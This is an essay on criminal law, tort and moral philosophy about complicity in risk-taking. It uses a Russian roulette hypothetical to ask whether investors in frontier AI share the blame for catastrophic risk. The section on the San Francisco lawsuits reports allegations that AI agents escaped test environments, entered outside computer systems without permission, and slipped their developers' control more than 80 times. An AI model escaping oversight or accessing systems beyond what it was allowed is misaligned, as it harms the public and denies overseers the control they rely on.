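Attempt is the most familiar crime that requires no harm. In England, people are guilty of attempt if they intend to commit an offence and do something "more than merely preparatory" towards it. This can require them to get very close to committing the offence. In *R v Campbell* (1991), police arrested a man about a yard from the door of a post office, carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he hadn't gone in. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in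 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, requires only a "substantial step" towards the crime. Waiting near the scene with the right equipment can be enough, so a court applying the code might well have convicted Campbell.

Shooter is not guilty of attempted murder under either test, because she knew only that Target might die. English law requires proof that she intended to kill Target, and the code requires proof that she either wanted Target to die or believed that Target would die.

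The drafters of the Model Penal Code dealt with people like her by creating an offence of reckless endangerment. A person commits it by recklessly doing something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Nobody has to get hurt, and the offender need not want anyone to be. If someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, the court presumes both the recklessness and the danger, so the prosecutor doesn't have to show which chamber the bullet was in. It is only a misdemeanour, however, with a maximum sentence of one year. In 1946 Pennsylvania's highest court upheld a murder conviction against a teenager who had killed a friend in a similar game. (Whether outcomes should make so much difference to punishment is a separate question.)

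The code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk, in a way that grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave. This excludes surgeons, because their risks are justifiable, and people who make toast, because their risks are not substantial. But if Shooter picked her revolver from a roomful of 100,000, she could argue that a one in 600,000 chance of killing Target was not substantial either. The best reply is probably that a risk taken for no good reason can count as substantial at a lower probability, but a jury would have to stretch the word quite far.

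England has no general offence of endangerment, but it has many specific ones, such as dangerous driving and having a firearm with intent to endanger life. Shooter might be guilty of the firearm offence as soon as she took the revolver home, if planning to play roulette on someone counts as intending to endanger that person's life. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, so an English court could punish her preparations far more severely than the American code allows for the game itself.

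A better model for companies is the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to avoid exposing the public to health and safety risks, as far as is reasonably practicable. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the trustees of the Science Museum in London, whose cooling system might have released the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anybody had breathed the bacteria in, or even that any had escaped into the street. Once prosecutors show that there was a risk, the employer has to prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more. Häggström wants to put a similar burden on AI developers, but would have them meet it before they release a model.

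### Damages come late, but court orders can come early

If Target learned about the game years later and sued Shooter, she would probably get nothing. A person who sues for negligence normally has to show an injury, and judges have been strict about what counts as one. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard claims from workers whose employers had carelessly exposed them to asbestos. They had small scars on the membranes around their lungs, which caused no symptoms but showed that they had breathed in asbestos and might later develop a fatal disease. The judges refused compensation for the scars, the risk and the workers' anxiety about it.

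There are exceptions. Firestone, a tyre manufacturer, had sent toxic waste to a landfill, and the chemicals had got into people's wells. In 1993 the California Supreme Court held that people exposed in this way could recover the cost of medical checks, if these were reasonably necessary, without showing that they were ill. But this compensates people for checks they need now because of the risk, not for the risk itself, and Target, who woke up in perfect health, needs no checks.

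Damages would be useless after human extinction, but courts can also order people to stop doing something dangerous before anyone gets hurt. English lawyers call such an order a *quia timet* injunction, from the Latin for "because he fears". It is hard to say how great the risk must be to justify one.

In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper manufacturer worried about a heap of chemical waste upstream of his mill, which would eventually produce a liquid that would ruin his paper if it reached the river. The judge refused to order the waste's removal. He required proof that the danger was imminent and that the damage would be very substantial, and he thought somebody might find a way to make the liquid harmless before it appeared. An AI company could similarly argue that research might make superintelligence safe before it is built. The judge left the manufacturer free to sue again if the danger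 became more pressing, but people who fear extinction worry that there will be no good time to do so.

American judges have sometimes been more willing to act. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order closing a toxic chemical dump above an old coal mine at Wilsonville and requiring its owner to remove the waste. Experts had said that the ground might subside and release the chemicals. One of the judges, Justice Ryan, added that courts should accept a lower probability of harm when the harm would be more severe. Under this principle, someone trying to stop an AI company wouldn't have to show that a catastrophe was likely. They would still need evidence that it was more than conceivable, and a judge would also consider what the public would lose if the work stopped.

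### Two ways to catch a helper

The law can punish helpers in two basic ways. Under accomplice liability, the helper is guilty of the principal's offence, but only if the principal commits it. Alternatively, legislators can make helping an offence in itself, which is complete as soon as the helper has acted.

The Law Commission's *Participating in Crime* (2007), a report by the body that recommends reforms of English law, illustrates the difference with a robbery. Two people agree to rob a third, and one keeps watch while the other approaches the victim with a knife. If the robbery goes ahead, the lookout is guilty of robbery, just like the man with the knife, and faces the same maximum penalty. If the police arrest the man with the knife before he reaches the victim, the lookout can't be guilty of a robbery that didn't happen. (An attempt by the principal would be enough to make the lookout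 an accomplice to that attempt.)

To convict Lender as an accomplice, a court would first need an offence by Shooter. Suppose, for simplicity, that she lives somewhere with the American offence of reckless endangerment and English rules about helpers. She commits the offence when she pulls the trigger, and Lender, who supplied the gun for that purpose, can be an accomplice to it. Saying that the sale was only business would not help Lender. In an English case of 1959, the judge Patrick Devlin remarked that a man who sells a gun for a murder can be an accomplice even if he cares only about the profit. Since a UK Supreme Court decision in 2016, English law has required accomplices to intend to assist the crime, but selling someone the means to do what she has announced is strong evidence of that intention. Under the American Model Penal Code, a helper must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating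 the offence, so Lender might go free if Lender wanted only the fee.

Under the old English common law, a person who encouraged a crime that never took place was guilty of incitement, but a person who only assisted it, for example by lending a gun that was never used, committed no offence. The Law Commission thought this gap had also damaged the law of accomplices, because judges had no lesser offence to convict helpers of and so had stretched accomplice liability to cover people who were much less to blame than the person who committed the crime.

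In one of the Commission's examples, a shop assistant sells a baseball bat after overhearing that the customer is likely to hit somebody with it. The cases at the time suggested that the assistant was guilty of assault if the customer did so. The Commission objected that the two shouldn't bear the same label and face the same penalty, because only the customer intended an attack. It wanted "parity of culpability", meaning that an accomplice should be about as blameworthy as the principal. It would have made the assistant guilty only of assisting, unless the assistant intended the attack.

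The Commission also had a more philosophical reason. In a 1993 consultation paper, it had pointed out that helpers' fault is complete once they have given their help, and nothing the principal does afterwards can increase or reduce it. This is close to Kutz's argument about Tally, and it led the Commission at first to propose abolishing accomplice liability altogether. By 2007 it had decided to keep both designs. Accomplice liability connects helpers with the crime they helped to bring about. It also spares prosecutors who can prove that two people committed a murder between them from having to prove which one struck the blow.

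Parliament took up half of the plan. It left the law of accomplices to the judges, but the Serious Crime Act 2007 created three offences of encouraging or assisting crime:

- Section 44 covers people who do something capable of encouraging or assisting an offence, intending to encourage or assist it.
- Section 45 covers people who don't have that intention but believe that the offence will be committed and that what they do will encourage or assist it.
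- Section 46 covers people who believe that their act will help with one or more of several offences but don't know which. An example might be a man who lends a van to a gang, expecting them to use it for either a robbery or a kidnapping.

In all three cases, helpers can be guilty whether or not anyone commits the offence. Lender knew what Shooter meant to do, so section 45 applies from the moment of the sale, even if Shooter never used the revolver. Lender could argue in defence that they acted reasonably, and a court would consider how serious the expected offence was and why Lender made the sale. The court would not accept that it was reasonable to help someone play Russian roulette on her housemate for a fee.

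For these offences, the act Lender expects from Shooter must be a crime, but Shooter need not commit it. If it were legal to play Russian roulette on a sleeping person, Lender could not be guilty of assisting an offence by selling the gun. Training a frontier model is not in itself a crime in England or the United States, so someone who pays for the training doesn't assist a crime merely because the result might be catastrophic.

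Judges can sometimes avoid this problem by treating the help as dangerous conduct in its own right. In *Khaliq*, a Scottish case from the early 1980s, two shopkeepers had sold children glue, together with containers for sniffing it. Although sniffing glue was not a crime, the court held that supplying these kits, knowing what the children would do with them, could be a crime because it endangered the children's health and lives. Similarly, selling Shooter a revolver "may place" Target in danger, so an American prosecutor could try charging Lender with reckless endangerment as a principal. Gardner's idea that Lender might be a principal in one wrong and an accomplice in another therefore has some legal support.

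### What if Lender has second thoughts?

The two designs differ most clearly when a helper tries to withdraw. Accomplices are liable for the principal's offence, so they can withdraw until she commits it. English courts require them to withdraw in good time and make clear that they are no longer helping, and expect more of them as the crime gets closer.

In a 1975 case, a burglar called Becerra had given his companion a knife to use if anyone interrupted them. When a tenant came downstairs, Becerra said it was time to go and climbed out of a window. The companion stabbed the tenant to death, and the Court of Appeal held that Becerra hadn't done nearly enough to withdraw. Two years later, however, the court thought a jury should have been allowed to consider whether a man named Grundy had withdrawn. He had told burglars about a house several weeks before they broke in, then spent the last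 two weeks trying to talk them out of it.

Under section 45, Lender committed the offence by selling the revolver, so it is too late to withdraw. Getting the revolver back may persuade a judge to pass a lighter sentence. The table is again based on the assumption that Shooter's game counts as reckless endangerment.

| What happens after the sale | Is Lender an accomplice? | Is Lender guilty under section 45? |
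|---|---|---|
| Shooter changes her mind and never plays | No | Yes |
| Shooter plays, and the chamber is empty | Yes | Yes |
| Lender regrets the sale and tells Shooter so, but leaves her the revolver, and she plays | Probably | Yes |
| Lender gets the revolver back and warns Target, but Shooter finds another and plays | Probably not | Yes |

One objection to the English offences is that they give Lender less reason to get the revolver back. Somebody who will be guilty anyway might prefer not to draw attention to the sale. The Model Penal Code also allows courts to convict people for help that came to nothing, by treating it as an attempt, but it avoids this problem by giving a defence to those who prevent the crime because of a complete and voluntary change of heart. An accomplice can escape liability under the code by making the help useless, warning the police in time or making some other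 proper effort to prevent the offence.

### The San Francisco lawsuits

In November 2026 two groups of plaintiffs asked the San Francisco Superior Court to make AI companies stop endangering the public. Both sued under civil law and relied on old ideas about nuisance and unfair business practices because the federal government has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale.

On 12 November, four nonprofits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Most of the opening pages of their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) repeat what the companies and their leaders have said about the danger. The complaint cites, for example, Anthropic's warning to prospective investors that a catastrophic incident might do more harm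 than the entire insurance industry could cover.

The nonprofits are asking for a court order rather than money. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the order would forbid the companies to develop or deploy any system more capable than the best they had when the suit began. It would also stop AI systems from carrying out or directing research into more capable ones by themselves.

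They rely mainly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a court to forbid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including ones that a company only proposes to engage in. That makes the law promising for stopping a danger early, but private plaintiffs can use it only if they have lost money or property. EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable says it moved resources from other work to deal with the risks of AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation's diverted staff time could count as such a loss.

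Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits object to. The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. Three of the five practices would be open to challenge even if no AI system had ever misbehaved.

| Claim | Made by | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Letting AI systems repeatedly improve themselves | Nonprofits | Danger alone |
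| Developing human-level AI or superintelligence | Nonprofits | Danger alone |
| Deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks | Nonprofits | Danger alone |
| Deploying systems that hack into other people's computers | Nonprofits | Past incidents |
| Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control | Nonprofits | Danger, with past incidents as evidence |
| Creating a public nuisance | Both | Past incidents and continuing danger |
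| Misleading the public about safeguards | California | Past statements and incidents |

The incidents, in which AI agents escaped companies' test environments or entered outside systems without permission, give the nonprofits a stronger claim than they have against building superintelligence. A business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law only if it breaks some other law, and many laws prohibit breaking into computers. No statute forbids building a superintelligence, so for that claim the nonprofits will have to persuade a judge that building it is unfair or that the danger is itself a nuisance.

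Meta declined to comment on the nonprofits' suit, and the other companies did not immediately reply to reporters, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response in court from any defendant as of 13 November. It also mentions a separate suit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down. If that suit succeeded, the companies would have a better excuse for not stopping together, at least until a government allowed it.

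California sued on 16 November, naming only OpenAI as a defendant. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the law simple and said a company must have proper safeguards before it builds or tests anything dangerous, whether it makes cars, toys or AI. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks financial penalties and orders to end the danger. Unlike the asbestos workers, Bonta isn't asking for compensation, and the penalties go to public funds instead of to victims.

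The state relies on incidents much more than the nonprofits do. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses it of knowingly testing dangerous models without enough oversight while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards. The complaint also covers future harm, alleging a "continuing threat" to any computer connected to the internet. In California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), a press release about the suit, the state objects to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. People who spend money on better security because they have heard about the danger are in the same position as Target buying a lock, so in Bowen's terms this objection is about more than pure risk.

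OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI takes the problem seriously and will keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry. His objection to California suing only OpenAI is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the charge. If anything, it helps the nonprofits, who sued all the laboratories. On 23 November, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported Bonta's remarks about the case but no action by the court.

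Other states have tried similar things. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to users of its chatbot, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal. Eight more states sued in October, seeking financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values. The plaintiffs in these cases are using past injuries to try to get courts to act on a danger that has not yet caused harm.

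Neither of the San Francisco suits names anyone for having invested in an AI developer. The nonprofits are suing Google, a large investor in Anthropic, over Google's own models. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business and owns part of it, is a defendant in both suits, but the plaintiffs treat it as part of the developer. Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, but neither is a defendant. California has also sued a hundred unnamed "Does", a standard way to leave room for adding defendants later, but it doesn't suggest that any of them is an investor.

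There are ordinary reasons for leaving investors out. The plaintiffs want model training to stop, which the developers can do, and shareholders aren't normally liable for what their company does. But under California nuisance law, it is enough for a defendant to have assisted in creating the nuisance. In 2017 a state appeal court largely upheld an order making three companies pay towards removing lead paint from old houses, since they had promoted it for indoor use when they knew it was dangerous. The money was for preventing future poisonings, so the cities and counties that sued didn't have to prove that the paint in each house had already made a child ill. Paying a company to build something is different from promoting paint, and neither set of plaintiffs has asked the court to decide whether it also counts as assisting.

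## Can a financier be complicit in the risk itself?

The plaintiffs in San Francisco weren't suing anyone for investing, so they didn't have to explain what investors had done wrong. People who think investors share the blame need such an explanation, and they could mean at least four things.

- Complicity in risking: the company wrongs people by exposing them to the danger, and this wrong is complete whether or not anybody dies. The financier contributes to it.
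- Inchoate wrong: it is wrong to pay for something that will probably turn out to be a wrong, even if the wrong never follows.
- Direct risk imposition: the financier's money makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, so the financier also endangers people. He is a principal in a small way, not an accomplice.
- Suspended complicity: the financier has nothing to answer for until the catastrophe happens, and only then becomes complicit in it.

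The original story about Lender gives us little help in choosing, since Lender comes out badly on all of these accounts except suspended complicity. Some variations do better:

- Shooter takes the revolver home and never plays.
- Shooter plays, but without Lender she would have bought a similar revolver from another shop the same afternoon.
- Someone else hired the revolver out to Shooter for a month. Lender buys it from that person and collects the rest of the hire fees.
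- Lender will supply only a twelve-chamber revolver, which makes the game half as dangerous.
- Lender has second thoughts and gets the revolver back before Shooter plays.

Nobody is harmed in any of these versions, and each has a counterpart in finance. A company may never build the dangerous system, other investors may be ready to supply the same money, and many people buy their shares from an earlier investor. Some financiers insist on precautions, and some withdraw.

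### Waiting until somebody dies

Suspended complicity is right that Lender isn't an accomplice to a killing, because there was no killing. Likewise, someone who buys shares in an AI company tomorrow won't be complicit in human extinction unless it happens. But Lender may still be complicit in endangering Target, and there are good reasons to think Shooter wronged Target by endangering her. To clear Lender of that too, one would have to agree with Hurd that risks aren't wrongs.

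The account is also of little use when the feared harm is extinction. If an AI system killed everybody, its financiers would become complicit only as everyone died, too late for anyone to tell them so or hold them responsible. That doesn't make the account false, but people mostly ask about complicity to decide whether to invest, so they need the answer beforehand. A supporter could reply that investing is callous even though it isn't yet complicity. He would then have to explain why it is callous, and would probably cite the danger or the likely wrong, as the other accounts do.

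### When Shooter never plays

If Shooter puts the revolver in a drawer and forgets about it, Lender isn't complicit in risking, because no game took place. It would still be odd to find nothing wrong with the sale.

Both the inchoate account and the direct account explain what was wrong. On the inchoate account, Lender equipped Shooter for a likely wrong. On the direct account, Lender put Target in danger. If Shooter was 60% likely to play and the game carried a one-in-six chance of death, the sale exposed Target to a risk of

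0.6 × 1/6 = 10%.

Only the direct account deals easily with a financier who hides evidence of danger from the company he funds. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, describes a man who gives a friend a gun, assures him that it contains only blanks, and encourages him to frighten someone by firing it. The man knows that the gun contains live ammunition, and the victim dies. The friend hasn't committed murder, so there is no murder to which the man could be an accomplice, although he is much the worse of the two. The financier could be in the same position. The company might be doing nothing wrong by the evidence it had, while the financier would be endangering people through it.

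Kaiserman also raises a difficulty for anyone who blames helpers for the risk they create. Suppose a man buys a gun to kill somebody, loses it on the way home, and stabs his victim to death instead. Or suppose he finds his victim already dead of a heart attack, or changes his mind and goes to the police. In each case the seller created the same risk by selling the gun, but did not help with a killing. A theory based only on risk does not distinguish helping from trying to help.

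The objection shows that the inchoate and direct accounts don't describe everything Lender might have done wrong, but not that they are mistaken about what they do describe. We could say that Lender acts wrongly by selling the revolver, and becomes complicit as well if Shooter uses it. Kaiserman admits that his objection won't trouble people who already doubt whether the law should distinguish attempts from completed crimes.

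A more practical problem for the inchoate account is how likely the wrong has to be. A bank that lends someone money for a car knows that he might drive it drunk, and nobody blames the bank. Norway has had to set a threshold of this kind for its Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil revenue. The fund has had ethical guidelines since 2004. According to Nagell (2011), in *Investor responsibility and Norway’s Government Pension Fund*, one of their aims is to avoid companies when there is a risk of complicity in grossly unethical behaviour.

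According to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*, the test in each case is whether there is an "unacceptable risk" that a company contributes to or is responsible for serious violations of ethical norms. The guidelines allow the fund to avoid a company because of what it may do next. The committee that laid the foundations for them thought an investor could be complicit only in things that were reasonably foreseeable and had a systematic or causal link to the company's operations. At the end of 2025 the fund owned shares in about 7,200 companies and had excluded 115 others on the Council's recommendation.

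Like the inchoate account, this test can be applied before the violation occurs and doesn't require showing that the fund's own money would make it more likely. The fund also refuses to invest in makers of nuclear weapons, although no country has used one in war since 1945. In October 2026 an expert committee proposed an exception for companies based in nuclear-armed countries that are allied with Norway and belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) reports that the committee pointed to the importance of NATO's nuclear deterrent. The committee seems to regard financing these weapons as generally objectionable but sometimes justified, as one would expect of a pro tanto wrong.

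Norway's policy shows that an investor can apply something like the inchoate account to thousands of companies. It doesn't prove that the account is true, because a fund may have other reasons to avoid a company, such as its own reputation. The Council's criteria don't mention AI, though one covers other particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms.

### How much danger does $100 buy?

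On the direct account, we can try to calculate how much danger a financier adds. The figures here are invented:

- There are 8 billion people.
- If the venture goes ahead, there is a 10% chance that it kills all of them. If it doesn't, it kills nobody.
- One investor's capital raises the probability that it goes ahead by one billionth, for example from 0.5 to 0.500000001.

The expected number of deaths that this investor adds is

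0.000000001 × 0.10 × 8,000,000,000 = 0.8.

He might not have to be rich to do this. If the venture can't happen with no funding, is certain to happen with $100 billion, and becomes more likely by the same amount with each dollar in between, then $100 raises its probability by one billionth.

This figure is hard to interpret. Measured by expected deaths, investing $100 is nearly as bad as killing someone. But the investment raises each person's chance of dying by only one in ten billion, which may be less than the risk from a neighbour's toaster, so any one person has hardly any complaint against the investor. The direct account therefore brings back the toaster problem, and anyone who accepts that account must decide whether tiny risks to billions of people add up to a serious wrong.

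The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Expected deaths added |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| The chance of killing everyone is 0.1% | 0.008 |
| Other investors would replace 99% of the money | 0.008 |
| Other investors would replace all of it | 0 |
| The venture will go ahead anyway, and the money only brings it forward by a billionth of a year | 0.08 |
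| The money makes it one billionth more likely that this company goes ahead instead of a rival whose venture has a 12% chance of killing everyone | −0.16 |

The timing row assumes that each year of delay would lower the risk by one percentage point. A billionth of a year is about a thirtieth of a second.

In practice, a venture's chance of going ahead doesn't rise steadily with each dollar invested. A company that is $100 short may find the money elsewhere, and one that has already raised enough gains little from another $100. Most investors therefore don't affect whether the venture goes ahead, though a few might determine it. This need not change the expected number of deaths from a $100 investment. If the venture would cause 800 million expected deaths, a one-in-a-billion chance of supplying the decisive $100 also amounts to 0.8 expected deaths.

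An investor who takes this arithmetic seriously might ask for credit as well as blame. Suppose that if all goes well, which has a 90% chance, superintelligence will save everyone now alive from dying of old age. By the same reasoning, his $100 saves

0.000000001 × 0.90 × 8,000,000,000 = 7.2

lives, and he looks like a philanthropist. But if the benefits don't entitle the company to impose the risk without asking, they don't entitle the investor to do so either. The calculation is better for comparing financiers' contributions than for deciding whether they may make them.

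### Money that somebody else would have supplied

An AI company seeking $10 billion might receive offers of $15 billion. If one investor dropped out, the company would accept the next offer, perhaps on slightly worse terms, and buy the same chips. On the direct account, an investor who stays in therefore adds almost no risk.

A financier can't always assume that someone else would have supplied the money. A well-known backer may attract other investors, so the company gains more than the backer's own money. An early investor may be the only person willing to fund two founders with an idea. The assumption is most plausible when many others already want to invest in the company.

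But every investor can say the same thing. Together they fund a venture that is expected to kill 800 million people, yet no single investor adds to the danger. We could still blame the company for all of that danger, but it would be strange if none of the investors had any share in it, when the company could have done nothing without them.

In a similar case from Bazargan-Forward, a villain asks local criminals for donations so that she can hire a hitman to kill a politician. She receives hundreds of small donations, which total far more than she needs, and hires the hitman. No single donation was necessary, so each donor could say that the politician would have died anyway. Nobody would accept this as an excuse, and there is more than one way to explain why.

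One explanation is that something can cause an outcome without being necessary for it. Kaiserman imagines three people who vote unanimously to elect a head of department. Two votes would have been enough, so no single vote was necessary. But any two votes were enough together, and neither would have been enough alone. Kaiserman concludes that each vote was a cause of the election because it belonged to such a pair. In the same way, each donation belonged to some set of donations that was just large enough to pay the hitman.

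This works well for money that the recipient spends, but Bazargan-Forward imagines a donation that lies unused at the bottom of the barrel. He thinks that even this donor is liable for the murder. He explains that the villain promised to hire a hitman if she received enough money, and each donor accepted the promise by donating. She therefore acts on the donors' behalf, and they are accountable for what she foreseeably does to keep her promise, whether or not their money helped.

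People who buy new shares in a company also give it money on the understanding that the company will use it for certain purposes. Bazargan-Forward thinks this sort of relationship is stronger if the agreement is formal and the stakes are high, and weaker if neither side thinks one is acting for the other. An agreement to buy new shares in an AI company is very formal, and the stakes are extremely high. But the directors don't take instructions from any one small investor, and he can't release them from their plans, so he is in a much weaker position than somebody who hires a hitman directly.

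Investors also don't want a catastrophe, whereas the donors did want the politician dead. This difference matters less when the wrong in question is imposing a risk. In another of Bazargan-Forward's examples, a disabled man asks someone to clean up his front yard, and she recklessly damages the neighbours' orchids while doing it. Bazargan-Forward thinks the man is liable to make good the damage, even though he didn't want her to cause any. If a company is reckless in pursuing a goal that an investor has agreed to pay for, that might likewise count against the investor.

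The other explanation, from Kutz, is that people are accountable for what they intentionally take part in. A venture capitalist who helps choose a company's managers and plan its growth clearly takes part in what the company does, even if another fund would have taken his place. He can therefore be complicit in the risk without having affected its size.

Kutz doesn't extend this to everyone who owns shares. Nagell reports that Kutz considers working for a company a pervasive relationship, unlike merely owning part of it. On his view, ordinary shareholders aren't blameworthy for owning shares, but they should help repair any harm the company does, as part of the responsibility of ownership. That rule is sensible for a company that pollutes a river. Nobody could make amends for human extinction, so any such duty would have to begin before the harm, perhaps with shareholders paying for safety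 research or for insurance against lesser disasters.

Even if replaceability doesn't excuse a financier, it may reduce his share of the blame. Kaiserman thinks one event can contribute more to an outcome than another, and he measures an event's share by dividing the probability of the outcome given that event by the sum of its probabilities given each contributing event. In his example, one man sells a killer a gun and another tells him where to find the victim. If guns are easy to get but only the informant knows where the victim is, the seller contributes much less.

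We can apply this to a dangerous training run that needs one backer's money and one team's expertise. Say that money is plentiful but such teams are rare. Given the backer's money, the run has only a 30% chance of going ahead, because the company still has to find the team. Given the team, it has a 90% chance, because somebody will probably pay for it. The backer's share in bringing about the run is then

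0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%.

If money were scarce and expertise common, the two probabilities would swap and his share would be 75%. So a financier with many competitors can claim he contributed less than someone who was hard to replace, which is more plausible than claiming he contributed nothing.

### Buying out an earlier investor

When Lender buys the revolver from the person who hired it out, Shooter already has it and gets no money from the sale. Lender starts collecting the hire fees. Most people who buy shares in a listed company are in a similar position, because they buy from another shareholder and the company gets none of their money.

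Such purchases can still help the company a little by supporting its share price. In *Ethical AI investments?*, an online discussion among people worried about AI, one participant tried to estimate how much Microsoft would lose if someone sold $300,000 of its shares, at a time when each cost about $300. The estimate goes like this:

1. The sale lowers the share price by one cent for a month.
2. If the price fell by $200, lenders would charge Microsoft two percentage points more interest. One cent therefore costs it 0.0001 percentage points.
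3. On debts of $60 billion, this comes to $60,000 a year, or $5,000 for the month.
4. Microsoft spends about a tenth of its money on AI, so it spends $500 less on AI.

By this estimate, buying $300,000 of shares has the same effect as giving Microsoft $500 for AI, or one dollar for every 600. The participant admitted the estimate was very rough and suspected some of the figures were too high. Microsoft was also buying back more shares than it issued, so a lower price might have saved it money. Another participant suggested professional investors would quickly correct any change in the price, so buying a share would only enrich those investors.

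An AI company that funds its growth by issuing new shares would care much more about its share price than Microsoft did. The prospect of later buyers also encourages early investors, who put money into risky companies partly because they expect to sell their shares at a profit. If nobody would ever buy a used revolver, fewer people would hire one out to Shooter. Later buyers as a group therefore help to pay for the danger, even though each can truthfully say that someone else would have bought the shares.

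On the direct account, an ordinary buyer of existing shares adds almost no risk. Whether he is complicit in the company's risking depends on what he does as an owner. If Lender knows what Shooter is planning, and the hire agreement lets Lender take the revolver back at any time, Lender helps her by leaving it with her. If Shooter is entitled to keep it until the end of the month, Lender can only ask her to return it.

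Most small shareholders can only ask a company to change, but some large ones may be able to do more. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, lists investors right after the AI companies among those who should act. It names the largest asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which have trillions of dollars of exposure to frontier AI and own parts of nearly every other large company. Having bought its shares from someone else doesn't excuse such a fund, though it may still be unable to control a company whose founders hold most of the votes.

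Many people will feel that this leaves something out. One participant in the discussion thought that selling shares had almost no effect, but that choosing to profit from something that might destroy humanity still seemed wrong. Gardner mentions a similar case in which multinational companies make higher returns by using cheap infrastructure that slaves built. He thinks this is arguably a wrong that compounds the original one, though he warns that calling it complicity can be misleading. If Lender looks forward to the hire fees, that may be objectionable, but none of the four accounts explains this objection, which is different from the charge that Lender put Target in danger or helped Shooter do so.

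### Asking for safety rules, and getting out

A Lender who supplies only twelve-chamber revolvers reduces the chance of killing Target from one in six to one in twelve. Whether this is a good defence depends on what Shooter would have done otherwise. If no other shop would have served her, Lender has raised Target's chance of dying from zero to one in twelve. Similarly, an investor who points to a dangerous project's safety committee has still added to the risk if the project could not have gone ahead without the investment.

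If Shooter would otherwise have bought a six-chamber revolver next door, Lender has made Target safer. On the direct account, that settles the case, because Lender has reduced the risk instead of adding to it. Someone who thinks in terms of complicity will be less comfortable, because Lender has still equipped Shooter to play Russian roulette on a sleeping woman. Lender can at most claim that this was justified, which would require that Lender made the sale to protect Target and couldn't have protected her better by calling the police.

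A financier who invests in a company to make it more careful has a better defence than one who invests for the money and occasionally asks about safety. His defence also depends on whether he would act if the company refused. The committee that reviewed the Norwegian fund's guidelines thinks that the fund's manager, Norges Bank, should normally try to influence a company first. NHH reports that the committee would keep exclusion in reserve in case this doesn't work. Without the possibility of exclusion, a company could listen to the bank's concerns and change nothing.

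Nagell argues that investors who can influence a company from within shouldn't automatically sell their shares to avoid complicity, though selling may still be the best way to use their influence. The philosopher Anthony Appiah, writing about investments in South Africa under apartheid, thought that selling could help people recognise a wrong. Nagell adds that if selling shares can shame a company, keeping them probably helps it look respectable, so staying invested and saying nothing isn't neutral.

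If Lender gets the revolver back in time and Shooter never plays, Lender isn't complicit in anything Shooter does. On the inchoate account, the sale was still wrong, though Lender has done a lot to put it right. On the direct account, Target was at risk only until Lender recovered the gun. The law of accomplices and the English offences of assisting crime differ over withdrawal in much the same way.

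When investors sell their shares, the company keeps the money and a buyer takes their place, though investors often call this withdrawing their money. It is more like selling the revolver to a new owner while Shooter still has it than like getting it back. A bank can take its money back by declining to renew a loan, and a corporate partner who has promised to invest in stages can stop before the next payment. Other financiers can try to persuade the company to change its plans, or warn the people it endangers.

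### Which account fits best?

The table gives the verdicts, assuming in the fourth case that Shooter would otherwise have used a six-chamber revolver. It has no column for suspended complicity because on that account Lender is answerable for nothing in any of the cases.

| Case | Complicity in risking | Inchoate wrong | Direct risk imposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter never plays | Not complicit | Wrong | Wrong |
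| Shooter would have found another gun | Complicit, though perhaps less so | Wrong | Little or no added risk |
| Lender buys the gun from an earlier lender | Complicit if Lender could take it back or joins in the plan | Probably not wrong | Little or no added risk |
| Lender insists on twelve chambers | Complicit, but possibly justified | Wrong, but possibly justified | Not wrong, because Target is safer |
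| Lender gets the gun back in time | Not complicit | Wrong, but Lender has made amends | Wrong, but the danger is over |

Complicity in risking gives the most believable answers when Shooter plays. It explains why Lender isn't excused just because a competitor next door would have done the same, and why someone who buys the revolver later is in a different position from someone who supplied it. It also distinguishes helping from trying to help.

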